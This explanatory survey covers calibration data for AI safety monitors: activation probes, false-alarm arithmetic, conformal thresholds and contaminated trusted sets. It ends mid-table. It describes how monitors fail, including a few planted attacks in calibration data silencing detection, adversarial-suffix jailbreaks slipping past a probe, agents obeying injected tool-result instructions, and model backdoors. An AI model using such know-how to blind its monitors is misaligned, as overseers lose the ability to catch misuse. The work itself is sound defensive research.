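# How much trusted clean data safety monitors need, and how they fail without it

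## What trusted clean data is and what monitors use it for

A safety monitor is a program that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states while people use the model, and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Developers run monitors to catch users who want help with a cyberattack or a weapon, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and models that misbehave without any prompting. To build a monitor, developers need examples whose status they already know, usually called a trusted set. Most of these examples are harmless, such as ordinary chats, routine coding tasks and outputs that somebody has checked. Checking examples takes time and money, so trusted sets tend to be small compared with the traffic a monitor will score. Researchers only partly know how small a trusted set can be, how much damage a few bad entries do, and what happens once real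 traffic stops resembling the set.

### From a request to an alarm

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The monitor's first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text, called activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

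Suppose a user asks how to store a solvent. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each token, the probe multiplies the model's activations by a set of learned weights and sums the results. A running average smooths this score, so one odd token is unlikely to push it over the threshold alone. Only if the smoothed score exceeds the threshold does the system pass the exchange to a second classifier, a language model that takes more compute to run. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe, and refuses if the result is too high. In a month-long shadow deployment on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

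This system used known examples in two ways. The team trained the probe on labeled exchanges. In their experiments, they also set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

### Error rates and rare harms

Two rates describe a monitor's performance at any threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that do. Suppose a probe gives five harmless requests the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and four harmful ones the scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.45, all four harmful requests and one harmless request raise an alarm, so the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 20%. An operator who wants to avoid that false alarm might raise the threshold to 0.85, which would reduce the FPR to zero but also reduce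 the TPR to 25%.

Researchers often report AUROC instead, which is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. The example contains 20 such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. It stays 0.85 whichever threshold the operator picks, although one threshold catches every harmful request and the other catches a quarter of them.

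Gao points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) that operators deploy a threshold, not an AUROC. Gao tested whether probes could predict if an AI agent that had just read a tool result containing planted instructions would go on to obey them. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had fixed 40 such cases in advance as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but two missing cases are unlikely to explain the gap between the AUROC and the detection rate.

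Low FPRs matter because harmful requests are rare. If a service handles a million requests and one in 10,000 is harmful, it receives 100 harmful requests and 999,900 harmless ones. A monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches 90 of the harmful requests but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, or about 111 false alarms for every harmful request it catches.

| FPR | False alarms per million requests | False alarms per true alarm |
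|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 556 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1.1 |

The table assumes a TPR of 90% in every row, which makes the lower rows look better than they should, because a stricter threshold usually catches fewer attacks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues measured this drop in *Beyond AUROC* (2026), using a simple probe on Llama-2. Averaged across twelve jailbreak families, the probe detected 70.5% of attacks when the false-alarm rate was capped at 5%, and 36.3% when it was capped at 1%.

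Developers deal with false alarms in different ways. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose thresholds using a weighted error that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. In Anthropic's two-stage design, a flag from the probe only triggers a second check, so false alarms matter less and the probe can flag one exchange in eighteen.

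An FPR also has to be stated per unit, such as a message, a task or a whole agent run. If a monitor has ten independent chances to raise an alarm during a harmless task, each with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The unit should therefore match what the operator has to deal with when an alarm goes off. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a probe that scores every token an agent reads or writes. The paper counts false alarms by trace, the full record of a run, and its main threshold flags at most 5% of harmless validation traces. In one harmful trace from the paper, the score climbs from near zero within 19 tokens, and the first token above the threshold flags the whole trace.

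### Reference, calibration and correction

Trusted data has three separate uses in monitoring. It serves as a reference set that shapes the score and as a calibration set that sets the threshold. It can also be used to correct a model that someone has tampered with or an inaccurate measurement.

Tehabsim and colleagues write the first two uses as a formula. Let s(x; R) be the score of a prompt x under the reference set R, let C be a calibration set of harmless prompts, and let α be the false-alarm budget. The threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of C, and the monitor raises an alarm when s(x; R) exceeds it. With 200 calibration prompts and a budget of 5%, about ten of those prompts score above the threshold. Changing C moves only the threshold, while changing R changes the scores and usually the threshold too. Their simple probe used 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts as its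 reference set and 200 curated instructions for calibration. So a reference set can include harmful material, provided that someone has reliably identified it as harmful.

Calibration can fail even when the scoring works. One of the detectors in the study, MTK, scores a prompt by how it ranks among those same 1,600 reference prompts in each layer of the model. The researchers set its threshold for 5% false alarms on Dolly, a dataset of curated instructions. With the same scoring, it then raised false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model. Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%.

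The better threshold then exposed a weakness in the reference set. On the Llama-3 model, MTK detected only 0.2% of the prompts in one attack family, SAA, which appends an adversarial suffix to a harmful request, even though its AUROC on that family was 0.918. After the researchers replaced 200 of the malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts and recalibrated, detection rose to 100%. It stayed at 0.2% when they swapped in 200 ordinary malicious prompts instead. Adding the SAA-style prompts also lowered average detection across the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%.

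Correction may not involve an alarm at all. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grader makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of human-labelled answers to remove the resulting bias. Suppose that, on the human-labelled answers, the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If the true share of correct answers is θ, the grader will accept a share p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ), which rearranges to θ = (p − 0.3)/0.6. When the grader accepts half the answers, only a third are correct. When it accepts 30%, none are correct, and it would take about 200 human labels to narrow the confidence interval to less than 0.1, even with unlimited machine-graded answers.

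A rival method, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the grader's average error on the labelled answers; *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula. But the average error depends on what share of the answers are correct, so the subtraction is wrong if the labelled answers are easier than the test answers. Lee and colleagues show that their own estimator avoids this bias, though it still requires the grader's two error rates to be the same on both sets.

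Repairing a model with too little clean data can make it less accurate on normal inputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when a trigger is present. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a method that uses clean examples to remove backdoors. On a traffic-sign dataset, a clean set equal to 1% of the training data was enough to bring the attack's success rate to zero, but the model's accuracy on normal images dropped from 94.23% to 70.17%. Accuracy held up when the clean set was 5% of the training data.

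### Trusted, clean, representative and large enough

The phrase "trusted clean data" tends to run together four properties, and a set can have some of them without the rest.

A dataset is trusted when the operator relies on a person or system that has vouched for its examples. In the work of Alfano and colleagues, that source is a language model that answers a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk of a conversation. When it is unsure of an answer, it may follow both branches. A chunk gets a label only if every branch still open ends in the same verdict. This leaves some chunks unlabelled in the hope of getting fewer wrong labels.

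A set is clean if it contains no bad examples, whatever its source. WildChat may not be clean, because it consists of real conversations, some of which may well be attempts at misuse, and its harmless labels come from automatic tools. Less obvious flaws matter too. Tehabsim and colleagues found three formatting artifacts among the malicious prompts that MTK draws from a public safety dataset. Across 50 random draws of the reference set for Llama-2, draws with more of these artifacts tended to give MTK a higher AUROC on SAA attacks (a rank correlation of 0.83), so the artifacts were accidentally inflating the result.

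Representative data resembles the inputs a monitor will receive in deployment. The Dolly instructions were harmless enough, but not much like the prompts chatbot users write. Kramár and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in length. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. One design they tried but did not select raised false alarms on 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and on 82% of harmless prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens.

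How large a set must be depends on what the operator wants from it. In one of Gao's tests, 23 independent harmless cases were too few to certify a false-alarm limit of even 10%, so the monitor had to abstain. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on roughly a quarter of their exchanges and found that using more did not improve it. Size also does not make up for a poor match. When Tehabsim's team cut their calibration set of real users' prompts to the size of the Dolly set, it still gave a lower false-alarm rate than Dolly did.

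### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The probes described so far learn from both harmful and harmless examples. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to do without harmful examples, so it relies on trusted data more heavily than any of those probes. It aims to flag outputs that a model produces through internal processes not seen on trusted inputs.

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of AI alignment. Its founder, Paul Christiano, described it in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Christiano imagines a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a robber swaps it for a fake or tampers with the cameras,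 the model predicts the same picture, but the reason for the picture is different. Christiano proposes finding the explanation that accounts for the model's predictions on the trusted examples, then checking whether that explanation still applies in each new case.

In the abstract version, ARC starts with a function f (a model together with some property of its output), a training set D and a new input x*. ARC then asks how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f can be attributed to the reasons that explain f's variation on D. Ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs instead, but a model may handle a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally.

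Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes an experimental setup with three parts: a function, usually a neural network; a distribution of trusted inputs, on which its behaviour is normal by assumption; and a distribution of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. The designer may have samples of the untrusted inputs but has no labels for them. With labels, this would be ordinary supervised learning. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests both "online" detection, in which the detector learns from trusted data alone, and "offline" detection, in which it also learns from the unlabelled test inputs.

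Because the trusted set is normal by assumption, any anomalous mechanism already at work in it counts as normal from then on. A harmless mechanism missing from the set may look like an anomaly the first time the model uses it. There are no labelled attacks to help correct the boundary between normal and anomalous.

There is also no agreed definition of a "reason", so working detectors use substitutes. Several model the statistical distribution of activations on trusted inputs and flag inputs whose activations fall far outside it. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead make many small changes to a model's weights and track how its loss, a measure of error, changes on each example. If the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on trusted examples, the model is probably handling them by the same mechanism. They test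 this mainly on backdoors, where the experimenter knows which inputs contain the trigger.

The theoretical version has progressed more slowly. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a recent overview by an ARC researcher, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda and "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has yet turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director writes that ARC still wants to use mechanistic explanations to detect misalignment, but expects that finding the explanations will be the bottleneck.

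## How many clean examples a false-alarm limit requires in theory

An operator has to choose the score that triggers an alarm, whether the monitor is a probe trained on attacks or an anomaly detector trained only on trusted inputs. Statistical theory gives exact minimum sizes for the calibration set used to choose that score. The minimum depends on the false-alarm limit, how confident the operator wants to be of meeting it, and what counts as one case, but not on how the monitor works. It assumes that every calibration case is harmless, and a set containing bad examples needs a separate analysis.

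### Ranking a new case against clean ones

Suppose an operator has n harmless calibration cases, none of which went into training the monitor, and higher scores are more suspicious. When a new case arrives, its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most the false-alarm limit α. With 19 calibration cases, a new score higher than all of them has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. If three calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 4/20, or 0.2. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) analyse this rule for spotting outliers using a clean dataset in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, although in their notation low scores are suspicious.

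The rule guarantees that a harmless new case raises an alarm with probability at most α. The proof only requires ranking the new score among the n calibration scores, from highest to lowest. If nothing sets the new case apart from the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions. If it lands in position k, then k − 1 calibration scores are higher, so p = k/(n + 1). The rule raises an alarm only when p ≤ α, which means k ≤ α(n + 1). At most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 positions satisfy this, so the probability of an alarm is at most α. Ties can only increase p, which makes false alarms rarer.

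The 1 in the numerator counts the new case itself. Without it, a score above every calibration score would get a p-value of zero and raise an alarm no matter how strict the limit. A harmless case scores highest with probability 1/(n + 1), so the guarantee would fail for any limit below that. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give the same reason for adding 1 in a broader family of tests in their textbook draft, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

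The condition that nothing sets the new case apart is called exchangeability. It means that reordering the n + 1 cases does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Chats drawn at random from a fixed log without replacement are also exchangeable, because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because each draw changes what is left. An operator could calibrate on some of those chats and rely on the guarantee for the others. The guarantee may not hold for next month's chats, because users may have started asking for different things. Some methods reweight the calibration cases or keep adjusting the threshold to cope with such changes.

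The proof uses no property of the scores beyond their order. Even a monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy the guarantee.

### The smallest possible p-value

With n calibration cases, no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1). If that minimum is above the false-alarm limit, the monitor can never raise an alarm, so a limit of α requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases. A 5% limit requires 19 cases, a 1% limit requires 99 and a 0.1% limit requires 999. The 200 curated instructions that Tehabsim and colleagues used for calibration are enough for a limit of 0.5% but not 0.4%.

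With 98 calibration cases and a 1% limit, the monitor can never raise an alarm. Its FPR is zero, which meets the limit, but its TPR is also zero. With 99 cases, it can raise an alarm only when a new score is higher than all 99 calibration scores. A single unusual harmless case can then set the threshold, and if its score is very high, the monitor may miss most attacks.

### What one calibration set delivers

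The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. In practice, the operator draws one set and may apply its threshold to millions of messages. Bates and colleagues observe that the guarantee suits a large group of researchers who each start from their own dataset, but may not satisfy an individual researcher.

If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, the FPR of a threshold chosen from a single calibration set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. This is because a threshold's FPR is the share of harmless cases that score above it. For a random harmless case, the share that scores higher is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The threshold is the ℓ-th highest calibration score, so its FPR has the same distribution as the ℓ-th smallest of n numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and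 1. That is this Beta distribution, and its mean is ℓ/(n + 1).

With a 1% limit and 99 calibration cases, ℓ is 1, and the FPR exceeds x with probability (1 − x)⁹⁹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives x = 3.0%, so one calibration set in twenty produces an FPR of about 3% or more. An operator with such a set would get about 30,000 or more false alarms per million harmless requests, instead of the planned 10,000. Half of all sets produce an FPR below 0.7%, so the average across sets is still 1%.

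With 999 cases, ℓ is 10, and one set in twenty produces an FPR of about 1.6% or more. Under this rule, extra data makes overshoots smaller but not less common. The chance of exceeding 1% rises from 37% to about 46% because the FPR distribution becomes more symmetric around its mean.

The relative spread of the FPR is roughly 1/√(nα), as Bates and colleagues note, where nα is the expected number of calibration cases above the threshold. With ten such cases, the FPR typically varies by about a third of its target. Reducing that to a tenth takes 100 cases above the threshold, or 10,000 calibration cases in total for a 1% limit and 100,000 for a 0.1% limit. Even with 1,600 calibration cases and a 1% limit, the FPR has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

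*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) reaches similar conclusions about engineering models, where each example may require a computationally intensive simulation. It studies prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, which corresponds to a 10% false-alarm limit. With 100 calibration cases, about 46% of the resulting predictors fall short of 90%, and about 10% fall below 86%. Results from 10,000 simulated calibration sets matched the Beta distribution.

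They also point out that a large dataset becomes a small one when the user needs a separate guarantee for each region of it. Likewise, a monitor operator who wants a 1% limit to hold for coding tasks, for medical questions and for each of ten languages needs a large enough calibration set for each group. A monitor calibrated on one pooled set could meet the limit overall while one group receives most of the false alarms.

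Without the small-sample correction, a threshold can exceed the false-alarm limit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a simulation of 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 cases of the class to be protected from false alarms. For each dataset, the researchers picked the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% for about half of these thresholds. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

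Measuring the FPR on fresh data then adds another source of error. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, stresses that finite samples affect both calibration and testing. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that the number of alarms in a future batch follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. With 99 calibration cases and a 1% limit, the next 1,000 harmless messages cause ten alarms on average, but there is a 9% chance that they cause none and about a 6% chance that they cause 30 or more. A first week with few alarms is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is good.

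Sharing one calibration set also makes all later p-values dependent, since an unlucky set distorts them all in the same direction. This matters if a monitor combines weak evidence from many messages, for example to catch an attack spread across them. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that if the messages outnumber the calibration cases three to one, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of about 20.5% in large samples, and they provide a correction. They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, still meets its limit on average despite the dependence.

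### Confidence in the threshold actually in use

Many operators will want a guarantee about their own threshold, such as 95% confidence that its FPR is at most α. Tong and colleagues derived the minimum calibration set size needed for such a guarantee.

Let t be the score that exactly a share α of harmless cases exceed. Any threshold below t breaks the limit. The most cautious threshold available from the data is the highest calibration score, and it falls below t only if all m calibration scores do. Each score has a probability of 1 − α of falling below t, so if the cases are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. The operator needs this to be no greater than δ, the accepted risk of ending up with a bad threshold. Taking logarithms gives

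m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05. The minimum is 59 clean examples, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%.

| False-alarm limit | Cases needed for the average guarantee | Cases needed for 95% confidence | Cases needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

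At 95% confidence, the minimum number of clean cases is about 3/α, where α is the false-alarm limit. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about half as many cases again, and making the limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many. (Tong and colleagues print 45 for a 10% limit at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% limit at 90%, but the formula gives 29 and 45, respectively.) Gao applies the same formula to monitors of AI agents. Certifying a 10% limit at 95% confidence takes at least 29 harmless cases, so the 23 in the test described earlier were too few.

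Collecting more than the minimum number of clean cases is usually worthwhile, because a minimum-size set forces the operator to put the threshold at the highest calibration score. The FPR there averages only 1/(m + 1). With 299 cases, that is 0.33%, a third of the 1% limit, so the monitor misses attacks that a looser threshold would have caught. With 999 cases, the operator can use the fifth-highest score and still have 95% confidence in the 1% limit, with an average FPR of 0.5%. Under the average guarantee, the same 999 cases would allow the tenth-highest score and an average FPR of 1%, so requiring 95% confidence still halves the average FPR the operator can use.

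These figures give no information about the TPR, as Gao emphasises, because the calculation uses no harmful cases. If many attacks score lower than the most suspicious 1% of harmless cases, a threshold that meets a 1% limit will miss them. More calibration cases let the operator locate that threshold more precisely, but they do not change how the monitor scores an attack.

Stronger assumptions about the data make it possible to use fewer examples than the minimum. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) considers a disease dataset with 31 cases in the class that matters, where the formula requires 59. It assumes a particular statistical model of the data and calculates the threshold from that model. This may be reasonable for well-studied measurements, but for a safety monitor it means extrapolating to harmless cases more extreme than any in the calibration set, and those are the cases that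 cause false alarms. Gao uses only observed scores for this reason.

The formula also assumes that the operator chose α before looking at the scores. Bates and colleagues developed adjusted p-values that hold for every limit at once, with whatever confidence the user chooses, but the adjustment makes each p-value larger. With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The strictest limit available is then 0.46%, about double the 0.23% that an operator with the same data could have used by committing to a single limit in advance.

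### Counting tasks instead of steps

Calibration cases from an agent's logs are easy to overcount. Suppose 59 rows are all copies of one harmless task. They are exchangeable, since reordering identical rows changes nothing, but they are not independent. With t set at a 5% false-alarm limit, the probability that all 59 scores fall below t is 95%, the same as for one score. For 59 independent tasks, it would be about 5%. Gao notes that exchangeability without independence is not enough for the high-confidence guarantee. Exact copies are an extreme example, but successive steps of one task share much of their context, so they also provide less information than the same number of separate tasks.

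Dependence between steps also affects the false-alarm rate per task. With an FPR of 5% at each step, the rate is about 40% for ten steps, as given earlier, and 64.2% for twenty. Both figures assume that the steps are independent, which real steps rarely are. Without that assumption, the rate for a ten-step task could be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks trigger an alarm at every step, to 50%, if no task triggers more than one. Testing more individual steps would not show which end of this range is closer to the true rate.

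An operator who wants a 5% limit per ten-step task could set a stricter limit per step. If the steps are independent, that limit is 0.51%, and certifying it with 95% confidence takes 585 steps. If steps within a task depend on each other, each of the 585 steps would have to come from a different task, and the 0.51% figure would no longer be reliable. A simpler option is to score each task by its most suspicious step and calibrate on whole tasks. That takes 59 tasks, or 590 steps, and requires no assumption about how the steps within a task are related.

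A monitor for industrial maintenance shows how misleading the wrong unit can be. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) considers a language-model agent that decides whether a machine needs repairs. The agent relies on a second model that predicts from sensor readings how many operating cycles the machine has left. An attacker who tampers with the readings could make a healthy machine look worn out, or hide that another is about to fail. The monitor, also called ConfGuard, compares each prediction with the recent predictions it accepted for the same machine. Remaining life should never rise, and it should fall by at most one cycle for each cycle the machine runs. If a prediction deviates too far from this pattern, ConfGuard passes the decision to a human.

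The researchers tested ConfGuard on simulated jet engines. One way they set the thresholds was to treat each 30-cycle window of sensor data as a separate case. They had 1,745 clean windows, far more than the minimum for a 5% limit, but these came from only ten engines. On 100 test engines, a version of ConfGuard that looks back at the last five accepted predictions escalated 14.0% of clean windows. For one engine in ten, it escalated about a third or more of the windows.

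Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so the 1,745 windows were far from interchangeable. ConfGuard also leaves rejected windows out of its history, so after a rejection it compares the next window with older predictions. This makes another rejection more likely, so one false alarm can start a run of them. The window-by-window calibration did not account for this because it computed scores as if ConfGuard had accepted every window.

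The researchers then calibrated on trajectories, meaning the whole recorded history of an engine. They ran the complete monitor over each of m clean trajectories, recorded the share of windows that it escalated, and widened the thresholds until

(sum of the m shares + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ 5%.

The 1 in the numerator stands for the worst possible new engine, on which every window raises an alarm. If the calibration trajectories and the new one are exchangeable, the expected share of escalated windows on the new engine is at most 5%, no matter how its windows depend on each other. Calibrating this way widened the thresholds by 40% to 44% and reduced escalations to 3.4% of clean windows.

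The choice of unit may not explain the whole difference, because the trajectory calibration also used 50 engines instead of ten. Window-by-window calibration does not always fail. A version of ConfGuard that looks back at 30 predictions escalated 2.7% of clean windows under both methods. But the operator could not have known this in advance, because the ranking argument does not cover windows that overlap and influence each other.

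Wider thresholds also make attacks easier to hide. On simulated machines that ran until they failed, trajectory calibration reduced the average share of clean windows that were escalated to 3.3%, from 9.8%. But a hidden attack could then trigger needless maintenance on 12.3% of healthy windows, up from 7.6%.

The 5% limit applies to the average across engines, so individual engines can exceed it. Even after trajectory calibration, the five-prediction version escalated at least 8.4% of windows on the worst tenth of the test engines. The limit also doesn't cap the chance that an engine triggers at least one alarm, which is what would matter if a single alarm shut the machine down.

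Trajectory calibration requires at least 19 engines for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit, the same minimums as for the conformal p-value but counted in engines. When the researchers tried a 1% limit with 50 engines, no threshold qualified, so the monitor never raised an alarm and a hidden attacker could trigger needless maintenance on every healthy window.

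## What theory says about impure trusted data

The minimum sizes above assume that every calibration case is harmless. Suppose an operator has 999 calibration cases and a 1% false-alarm limit, so the monitor raises an alarm only when at most nine of those cases score at least as high as the new one. Suppose also that ten of the cases are unnoticed attacks that outscore every later attack. Each later attack then has at least ten calibration scores above it and a conformal p-value of at least 1.1%, so the monitor never catches one. It will also rarely raise a false alarm, and the operator may take the lack of alarms to mean that there are no attacks.

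With n calibration cases and a false-alarm limit of α, the number of such contaminants needed is α(n + 1), rounded down, or roughly a share α of the set. Collecting more cases does not help if the contaminated share stays the same. Fewer contaminants are needed if the operator demands more confidence that the limit holds. For 95% confidence in a 1% limit, the operator sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 999 scores, and five bad cases can silence the monitor. With 299 cases, the minimum for that confidence, one bad case can silence it.

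The example assumes that the contaminants are more blatant than later attacks, as old and crude jailbreaks might be. Contaminants that are typical of later attacks reduce detection less. Suppose they come from the same distribution as later attacks, and the monitor scores every attack above every harmless case. With ten contaminants, a new attack triggers an alarm if it outscores at least one of them, which happens with probability 10/11, or 91%. With 20, it must rank in the top ten of 21, and detection drops to 48%. With 50, detection drops to 20%.

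### Why false alarms usually become rarer

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analyze how contamination affects the false-alarm rate. Their calibration set contains n cases, of which n₀ are harmless and n₁ are bad. The harmless cases are independent draws from one distribution and the bad ones from another. The operator cannot tell the two kinds apart and applies the usual rule to the whole set.

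As with a clean set, a new harmless case raises an alarm if it ranks in the top α(n + 1) of all n + 1 scores, but bad calibration cases now occupy some of those places. The new case is equally likely to hold any rank among the n₀ + 1 harmless ones, so its chance of an alarm is at most the number of places left over, divided by n₀ + 1. If h is the expected share of the bad cases that score above the threshold, this gives the paper's lemma:

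P(false alarm) ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (h − α).

With 994 harmless cases and five bad ones in the trusted data, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm limit flags a new case if it ranks among the ten most suspicious of all 1,000. If the bad cases take five of those ten places, a new harmless case has a 5 in 995 chance of raising an alarm, or about 0.5%. The bad cases have raised the threshold, so the monitor also misses more attacks.

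The effect reverses when h is smaller than α, meaning that bad cases cross the threshold at a rate below the false-alarm limit. This requires a monitor that does worse than chance on that type of attack, as MTK did when it caught only 0.2% of SAA jailbreaks on Llama-3. If a calibration set contained 100 of those SAA prompts and 900 harmless ones, the lemma would allow a false-alarm rate of up to 5.5%, even with the limit set at 5%.

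Even in the worst case, random contamination cannot raise false alarms by much. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) derives the exact range of thresholds possible when a share c of the calibration distribution is arbitrary. The paper studies prediction intervals, but the same quantiles set a monitor's threshold. For a large calibration set and c below the false-alarm limit α, the actual false-alarm rate is between (α − c)/(1 − c) and α/(1 − c). With a 1% limit and 0.5% contamination, that is between 0.503% and 1.005%. Once c reaches α, the lower end is zero and the threshold can be as high as the contaminants' scores.

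The same paper bounds how far the threshold can move, and this bound is inversely proportional to the density of clean scores near the threshold. Strict limits put the threshold in the far tail, where clean scores are sparse, so a few contaminants can shift it a long way.

Operators can correct for the small increase in false alarms. Zhang and colleagues cite a correction by Barber and colleagues that replaces the limit α with α(1 − c), which turns a 1% limit into 0.995% when c is 0.5%. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), a method for spotting unusual periods in people's texts, instead assumes that at most b of the n reference cases are bad and computes the p-value as if there were only n − b cases in total. The true number of bad cases in its Amazon data is unknown, so the paper treats b as an assumption to vary. Both corrections keep false alarms within the limit by making the monitor less likely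 to raise an alarm, so it also misses more attacks.

How reassuring this is depends on which error is more serious. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same result for particle physics, where real signals can leak into the reference data, and concludes that the method "fails safe". Physicists mainly want to avoid announcing a particle that does not exist. For a safety monitor, the more serious error is usually a missed attack, which contamination makes more likely. The paper also lists exceptions in which false alarms can exceed the limit: adversarial contamination, leaked signals with low scores, and contamination of the data used to train the score.

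### Removing the bad cases

An obvious remedy, which Bashari and colleagues call Naive-Trim, is to delete the most suspicious calibration cases, those with the highest scores, up to a guess at the number of bad ones. But some harmless cases also score high, and without them the calibration set understates how high harmless scores can go.

Suppose the operator of the 999-case monitor suspects ten bad cases and deletes the ten highest-scoring ones, but all 999 were harmless. The rule then puts the threshold at the ninth-highest of the remaining 989 scores, which was originally the 19th-highest. The average false-alarm rate rises to 1.9%, nearly double the limit. Guessing the right number of bad cases does not solve this, because if the monitor ranks some harmless cases above some bad ones, the operator will delete some harmless cases and keep some bad ones.

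Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, describes trimming as conditioning the data on a rule rather than purifying it. According to Wang, trimming helps when the deletion rule separates bad cases from clean ones but is unrelated to the monitor's score among the clean ones. Naive-Trim fails the second condition because it deletes cases based on the monitor's own score. A separate signal, such as whether the provider later banned the user's account, might do better.

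Label-Trim, the method Bashari and colleagues propose, uses a small number of human labels on the same suspicious cases. The operator has someone check each of the highest-scoring calibration cases, typically 50, and removes only the confirmed bad ones. In the opening example, ten labels would be enough to find all ten contaminants. Bad cases with low scores stay in the set, but as the lemma shows, they barely affect the threshold.

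Checking only some cases complicates the proof. The operator knows the status of the top calibration cases but not of the new case, so the new case is no longer interchangeable with the harmless ones. The proof therefore uses a hypothetical procedure that has one extra label and treats the new case as part of the calibration set. This procedure's threshold is never higher than the real one, so its false-alarm rate is an upper bound on the real rate. The resulting bound is the lemma's bound applied to whatever bad cases remain, plus 1/(n₀ + 1). It requires that the number of labels be at most α(n + 1). For 50 labels, that means at least 2,499 calibration cases for a 2% limit and 4,999 for a 1% limit.

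The researchers tested these methods on nine datasets, with 100 random splits of each. In the six image datasets, ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs were the harmless cases and images from other collections were the bad ones. The table gives averages over those six for a 1% limit.

| Method | FPR, 1% of set bad | FPR, 3% bad | FPR, 5% bad | Detection at 5% bad, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
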